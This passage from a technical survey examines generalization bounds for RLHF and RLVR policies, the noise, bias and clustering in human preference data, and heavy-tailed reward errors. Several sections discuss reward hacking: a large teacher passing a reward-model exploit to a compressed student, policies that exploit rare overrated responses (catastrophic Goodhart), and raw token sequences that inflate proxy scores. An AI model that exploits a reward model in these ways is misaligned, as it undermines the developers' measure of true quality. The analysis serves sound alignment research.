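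These guarantees apply to the compressed model but not necessarily to the original, as noted in the 2025 paper on unmodified networks. A developer who wanted the guarantees would have to deploy the compressed policy.

A model with more parameters does not always have a longer description. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduces a code based on training data that models generate themselves. Among language models trained on the same 2 billion tokens, the larger ones had both better error bounds under this code and better test loss. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues' larger reward models did better with the same comparisons, although 2 billion tokens is a much larger sample than a few thousand human judgements.

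The choice of prior matters a great deal when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies methods that search for a better prompt without changing the model's weights. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a description length of 230 nats under a uniform prior, which gives a vacuous penalty of 1.08 with 100 examples. If a language model that has not seen the examples assigns the same prompt a probability of e^(−40), the description length falls to 40 nats and the penalty to about 0.46. An informative prior helps only if it assigns high probability to useful prompts.

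### The penalty for a 13-parameter adapter

The 13 numbers in Morris and colleagues' adapter reweight fixed random changes to the model. Stored as 16-bit values, they take up 208 bits, so the class contains at most 2^208 policies and ln|H| is 144. For δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound, √((ln|H| + ln 20) / (2n)), gives the penalties below. The last row is for the earlier rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model.

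| Trained parameters | Bits | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 208 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 1,920 | 2.58 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 3 million | 48 million | 408 | 129 | 41 |

If a policy from the 13-parameter class gets 20% of 1,000 comparisons wrong, its true error rate is at most 47%, a limit barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 10,000 comparisons and the same observed error rate, the limit is 29%. For the 1,571 medical preferences that Wu and colleagues collected, the bound would add 22 percentage points to the observed error rate, or 45 if the sample size is the number of clinicians.

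Rounding the rank-1 adapter's parameters to one bit each would still leave a penalty of about 10 with 10,000 comparisons, so the developer also has to cut the number of independent parameters.

The guarantee for 13 parameters also has two practical limits. It covers how well the policy ranks existing responses, not the quality of the responses it writes. It is also useful only if some setting of the 13 parameters predicts people's choices well. Training this few parameters was much less effective for imitating worked solutions than for reinforcement learning, and fitting a policy directly to comparisons may resemble imitation.

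The mathematics results of Morris and colleagues can also illustrate which class SRM would pick. The sample is the 7,500 GSM8K training problems, which have known answers. The unchanged model got 24% of test problems wrong, the model with 13 trained parameters 9%, and the model with 120 trained parameters 5%. Using these figures in place of training errors, and dividing δ equally among the three classes, gives sums of 0.26, 0.19 and 0.35, so SRM would pick 13 parameters. With fewer than about 2,300 problems, it would pick the unchanged model and miss a real improvement of 15 percentage points. It would need about 185,000 problems to pick 120 parameters.

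### Bounds for reinforcement learning with a checker

Zhu, Alur and Kang computed bounds for policies with 4 billion parameters in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). A program scores each response, for example by checking a mathematical answer against the correct one or running code against tests. The sample is therefore a set of prompts, and the method uses no preference comparisons or reward model.

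Their first problem was that a language model's responses are random. To choose a token, a model can add independent random noise from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, to the score of each possible token and take the highest total. This gives exactly the usual probabilities. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the policy, and since the noise does not depend on the policy, the usual argument with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound applies. For m prompts with k responses each and rewards between 0 and 1, every policy with a description of b bits satisfies

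true reward ≥ measured reward − (1 + 1/√k) √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

To get a good policy with a short description, they train it in stages, a scheme they call Progressive RLVR:

1. Train a teacher with reinforcement learning, using an ordinary adapter of rank 64 and no KL penalty.
2. Give a student a much smaller adapter of Morris and colleagues' type, with 16 trained parameters at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all.
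3. Let the student write responses, and train it to match the teacher's probability for each token.
4. Round the student's parameters to five values and compress the result.

The final student kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its adapter was on average about 15,000 times as compressible. Stages 2 and 3 both mattered. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the bounds were 15% lower on average. An ordinary rank-1 adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds however coarsely they rounded it.

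Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the untrained model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The table gives the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy implied by the formula, which includes 0.02 because accuracy was measured on only 4,096 of the prompts. The last column gives the penalty for the same policies if only 10,000 prompts were available.

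| Task | Prompts | Bits | Gap | Gap with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

For database queries, they also computed a bound on the reward used in training, which is −1 for a malformed query. They report a guaranteed reward of 0.56, compared with 0.64 measured for the student and 0.04 for the untrained model. For rewards ranging from −1 to 1, their formula gives a gap of about 0.12 between the measured and guaranteed rewards, not the reported 0.08. This would lower the guarantee to about 0.52, still far above the untrained model's 0.04.

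The bounds depend on a supply of prompts that a program can score with very little compute. Each of the two training runs used 200 steps of 64 prompts, so the policies can have learned from at most 25,600 prompts per task. The formula counts all the prompts in the collection, which is legitimate because the policy's reward is measured on all of them. If the mathematics collection had contained only those 25,600, the penalty would have been 0.36.

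A held-out test would give a tighter guarantee than the compression bound. For one finished policy and 4,096 new prompts with 64 responses each, the penalty is about 0.024, however many bits it takes to describe the policy. Zhu and colleagues use a held-out bound for prompts from other domains, where they do have separate labelled data. The compression bound is more interesting as evidence that a useful policy can have a short description than as a guarantee.

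The method is only partly SRM. Each policy's penalty depends on its description length in a code fixed beforehand, as SRM requires. Zhu and colleagues also applied SRM to the level of rounding by trying ten levels, keeping the one with the best bound, and adding four bits to the description to account for the choice. However, they fixed the number of trained parameters in advance, and neither training stage penalises description length. The teacher can also come from a far larger class than the one that determines the penalty.

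This freedom to search would be dangerous with a reward model. The theorem holds for any fixed reward function with a limited range, so a developer could apply it to a reward model's scores. A large teacher could then find an exploit and transfer it to the student in a few thousand bits. The bound would correctly guarantee a high proxy reward on new prompts but would imply nothing about the true reward. A faulty checker would cause the same problem.

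### A bound based on stability

Li and colleagues bound the policy's distance from the optimum using algorithmic stability, without any measure of capacity. Stability here means that replacing one of the m training prompts barely changes how well the trained policy does on any prompt. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the training prompts cover all the features that matter, except for a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The resulting rate does not depend on the number of features.

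The sample again consists of prompts, and the learner knows the true reward of every response. This second assumption is so strong that a finite number of prompts recovers the optimal policy exactly if they fully cover the features. Li and colleagues also prove that the guarantee improves with longer training. With full gradient steps, the error from stopping early falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps, so matching the 1/√m rate with m = 1,000 prompts takes on the order of a million steps. The theorem does not cover learned rewards, for which longer training leads to overoptimisation, and it has been tested only in simulations with up to 32 dimensions.

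### Bounds for reward models

Two bounds from 2026 concern the comparisons themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, propose a reward model that first estimates how much each of several objectives matters for a prompt, then estimates features of each response, and combines the two into a score. Both estimates are probability distributions, and training penalises their KL divergence from fixed priors. The paper's PAC-Bayes bound limits how often the model misjudges new comparisons. Its penalty is

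√((D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)),

where D is the sum of these divergences over all n comparisons.

Since D is a sum over the data, it normally grows with n. If each comparison contributes 0.1 nats, the penalty approaches √0.05, or about 0.22, and more comparisons cannot reduce it below that. D also includes nothing for the network's weights, although training chooses them from the same comparisons, so it is doubtful that the standard PAC-Bayes theorem covers this case. The paper gives no numerical value for the bound. The new design raised accuracy on a cleaned set of AI-labelled comparisons from 89.0% to 92.4%, but those comparisons come from a dataset of about 64,000 annotated examples, which is not scarce. The theorem also covers only new comparisons from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee once a policy is optimised against the reward model.

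*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound that, under strong assumptions, still holds when a policy is optimised against the learned reward. The paper bounds the error in the reward model's parameters, not in its predictions. If every parameter is nearly correct, so is the score of every response, including responses that nobody has compared. A policy that maximises the learned reward then cannot lose much true reward.

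To estimate every parameter, the comparisons must provide information about all of them. For each comparison, the gradient of the difference between the two scores shows how that difference responds to each parameter. The number α measures how much these gradients vary in the direction where they vary least. For a reward that is linear in its features and has d parameters, the loss of true reward is at most of order √(d/(αn)).

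The earlier linear reward model can express a reward difference of at most 2. Even in the favourable case where it has ten features that vary equally across the comparisons, their bound on the loss falls below 2, the largest loss possible, only at about 6,700 comparisons. If a separate parameter determines the reward for the peculiar kind of response, and no comparison involves that kind, α is zero and the bound is infinite. The same happens whenever the reward model has more parameters than there are comparisons, so the smallest reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments would need at least 3 million comparisons for a finite bound.

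Chen and colleagues use their theory to choose which comparisons to collect. In a simulated running task, they fitted a reward model with 84 parameters to 100 comparisons, and it predicted 73% of all comparisons correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96%. Policies trained on the reward model with the α-chosen samples also came closer to those trained on the true reward. This was one small task with a known reward, but the additional information came from better coverage, and the class stayed the same size.

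A small policy class could still tighten a guarantee that accounts for coverage. Huang and colleagues' theorem for chi-squared preference optimisation includes the factor √(C ln(|Π|/δ)/n), which is 0.24 for the 208-bit class with a coverage coefficient C of 4 and 10,000 comparisons. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the theorem multiplies this factor by at least e², so the bound falls below 1 only after about 32,000 comparisons, even ignoring a further constant. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the best policy under the combined penalty, which is unlikely with only 13 parameters.

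## Human preference data and the assumptions of the bounds

Unlike a gold model, people make mistakes, share biases and want different things, and each person often judges many pairs. Random mistakes do the least harm, because their effect is like that of having a smaller sample.

### Random mistakes

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If each person has a fixed preference but reports the opposite with probability ε, the flip rate, then two reports agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 0.68 when ε = 0.2. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), people re-labelled 100 random pairs from *HH-RLHF* and disagreed with the original label on 33, which also fits a flip rate of about 0.2.

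People can disagree about a comparison without preferring opposite options. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. The other disagreements involved ties.

Flipped labels pull every observed preference towards an even split. If 60% of people really prefer one response, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the observed share to 56%. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% level requires about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is here the distance from an even split. The flips therefore raise the requirement from about 263 judgements to 731.

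Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate ε of flipped labels. If the policy has d parameters and the responses in the n labelled comparisons cover the relevant features well, the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). Matching the bound for labels without flips therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons.

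| Flip rate | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips | Value of 2,000 comparisons, in comparisons without flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 1,280 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 720 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 320 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 80 |

These factors may count some noise twice, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent answers on close pairs. An agreement rate alone cannot show how much disagreement comes from mistakes rather than close calls. For example, if two responses differ in reward by 1.39, a person prefers the better one 80% of the time under the model, so two answers agree only 68% of the time even if no labels are flipped.

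SRM appropriately requires more data to select a larger policy class when preference labels are randomly flipped. Flips at rate ε change a policy's error rate from e to ε + (1 − 2ε)e, which keeps the ranking of policies but shrinks the differences between them. In the earlier four-class example, a flip rate of 0.2 delays SRM's move from the class of 1,000 policies to the largest class from 410 comparisons to about 1,150. SRM makes this adjustment even if the developer does not know the flip rate.

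### Biases that people share

Biased labels are a harder problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises evidence that longer responses are over-represented among preferred responses, and that controlling for length substantially reorders models ranked by public votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human comparisons, which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. In the re-labelling of *HH-RLHF*, people disagreed with 55 of 100 labels that an algorithm had flagged as possibly favouring agreement with the user, compared with 33 of the 100 random labels.

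*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that checking whether annotators agree does not remove a bias they share. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, attributes many such biases to ordinary human judgement rather than annotation errors. These biases are therefore hard to eliminate when collecting the data.

Inconsistent annotators' ratings can lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

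A small example shows how a shared bias affects SRM. Suppose the better response is longer in half of all pairs, and people choose it in 90% of those pairs. In the other half, the better response is shorter, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The class contains two policies: Q, which always ranks the better response higher, and L, which always ranks the longer one higher. Q disagrees with 35% of the labels and L with only 25%, although L is wrong about half of all pairs.

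The probability that L fits the sample better than Q, and so is wrongly chosen, rises from 69% with 20 comparisons to 91% with 100 and over 99.99% with 1,000. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class penalty is only 0.04, so the developer gets a valid guarantee that L will disagree with at most about 29% of future labels. Held-out comparisons have the same bias and lead to the same choice.

Shrinking the class helps only if it removes L, but SRM is more likely to remove Q. Length is easy to measure, so L has a much shorter description than any rule for recognising good answers. If the first class contains only L and the second contains both policies, SRM keeps selecting the first class no matter how many comparisons are collected.

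A developer who knows about the length bias can correct for it, but this uses knowledge from outside the comparisons. The correction may also shift the bias to other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be linked to a length correction.

### Comparisons that share a person or a prompt

Suppose that each person judges m pairs, and let ρ be the correlation between a policy's errors on two comparisons by the same person. The standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to related test prompts, is

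design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and effective sample size = n / design effect.

If 20 people judge 100 pairs each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 2,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 183 independent ones. For a class of 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the capacity penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.16. Further comparisons by the same 20 people cannot raise the effective sample size above 200. If 400 people had judged five pairs each, the effective sample size would have been about 1,430.

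Even a small correlation matters when each person judges many items. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design with 65 participants, calculates that with 24 judgements per person, a ρ of 0.05 would inflate standard errors by 47%. For the 1,571 medical preferences that Wu and colleagues collected, a ρ of 0.1 would give an effective sample size of about 1,170, or somewhat less because some clinicians contributed more than others.

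Correlations can be much larger when items share a question. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines 25,028 scores for partial solutions to 500 questions and estimates that they are equivalent to between 812 and about 1,300 independent scores. The data were scores for a model's reasoning rather than human comparisons.

There is also evidence that clustering by prompt can be harmless. Lee compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for correlation within prompts, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, because users rarely enter the same prompt. The test did not cover correlation between votes by the same person.

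The effective sample size is an approximation based on variance, so an SRM bound that uses it is not a proven guarantee. A developer who needs a proven guarantee can set n to the number of people instead, as in the earlier cautious choice of n = 357 for the clinicians.

### One reward for people who disagree

Many disagreements between annotators reflect taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. Differing views on how long an answer should be contributed to 38% and 44% of these disagreements, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%.

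A single Bradley-Terry reward can misdescribe everyone in such a group. Suppose that 60% of people choose short answers 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose long answers 95% of the time. Overall, people choose the short answer 59% of the time, so the fitted reward difference is 0.36 in favour of short answers. Each person's reward difference is 2.94 in favour of the length they prefer. If the reference policy writes short and long answers equally often, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 writes short ones 97% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer long ones.

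Real reward models often predict stronger preferences than this one does. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models separated the two responses about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. For pairs that most annotators considered tied, one large open model gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning. Conflicting labels may also encourage a model to rely on superficial features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn cues such as text format.

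More comparisons do not solve this problem, because the fitted reward converges to the same compromise. A larger reward class that accounts for who is judging could represent both groups, but each group's reward must then be learned from fewer comparisons. Such a class also does not help where people have no real preference. In conversations that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

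### Reusing comparisons

SRM assumes that the developer fixes the classes before drawing the sample. Liu and colleagues liken the feedback between reward model and policy to adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results influence later analyses of the same data.

Collecting comparisons from the current policy improves coverage, but the old labels helped to choose that policy, so the pooled comparisons are neither independent nor from one distribution. An ordinary bound still holds for the newest batch alone, because the policy that produced its responses was fixed before anyone labelled them. With 1,000 comparisons in five equal batches, the sample size n in that bound is 200.

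Redesigning the classes after seeing results causes a similar problem even if the comparisons stay the same. The table compares four valid procedures for a developer who has 1,000 comparisons in total, sets δ = 0.05 and tries five classes of 1,000 policies each.

| Procedure | Comparisons in the bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all five classes in advance and split δ among them | 1,000 | 0.08 |
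| Redesign the class each round and use fresh comparisons, with δ split among rounds | 200 | 0.17 |
| Redesign the class each round but reuse all the comparisons, with δ split among every class that could arise | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| Use 800 comparisons in any way, then test one final policy on the rest | 200 | 0.09 |

In the third procedure, the developer sees only the lowest training error in each round, rounded to a percentage point. There are 101 possible values, so five rounds could lead to about 105 million different classes. Dividing δ among all of them still loosens the bound less than dividing the data would, because the penalty depends on δ only through a logarithm. But the guarantee fails if the developer also reads individual comparisons and uses them to design the next class.

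The final test has a low penalty because it covers only one policy. The developer cannot use it to choose between policies, and a second test of a revised policy would need either new comparisons or a share of δ reserved beforehand.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The bounds for KL budgets assume that extreme errors are sufficiently rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

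Their construction makes extremely overrated responses slightly more common. Suppose that the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Under the reference policy, errors above 1,000 points occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500 points. A policy that produces them in 0.5% of responses raises its proxy reward by about 7.5 points, at a divergence of 0.07 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million points in five of every million responses gets the same increase at 0.00014 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average error could be at most 0.38 at the first divergence and 0.02 at the second.

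Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The true reward need not fall, but it stays close to the reference policy's despite the huge proxy reward. For SRM, the earlier penalty for a KL budget becomes infinite, however small the budget, because the inequality behind it uses the average of e^(tf), where f is the error. Heavy tails make this average infinite for every positive t.

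Light-tailed errors are not sufficient for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit, both it and the errors are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They then give an example in which the errors depend on the true reward. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, yet under very strong selection the expected true reward returns to 0. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

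*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case. If the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If right answers score one point higher on average but the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.3 larger, this happens at about N = 260.

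Tests of real reward models have mostly found light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats.

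These tests measured scores rather than errors, and a sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in a million. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails that range from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but it uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to a fixed maximum, and a reward with a maximum cannot cause catastrophic Goodhart.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also notes that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. A stronger reward model served as the true reward. Its score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually levelled off under Rényi penalties, which punish large density ratios more and include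 a close relative of Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty. Large powers also make high scores bigger relative to a penalty of fixed strength, which may account for part of the collapse.

Raising scores to a power does not change their order, so the altered reward model predicts the same winner in every comparison. A developer would therefore not detect the heavier tail from its training error or held-out accuracy.

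In a further experiment, heavy tails arose without any alteration. A policy learned to send raw token sequences to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored them without seeing the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, but a reward model whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary responses can evidently produce heavy-tailed scores on responses that optimisation finds.

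Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart because no response can then contribute more than the cap. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce its own error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid the largest losses.
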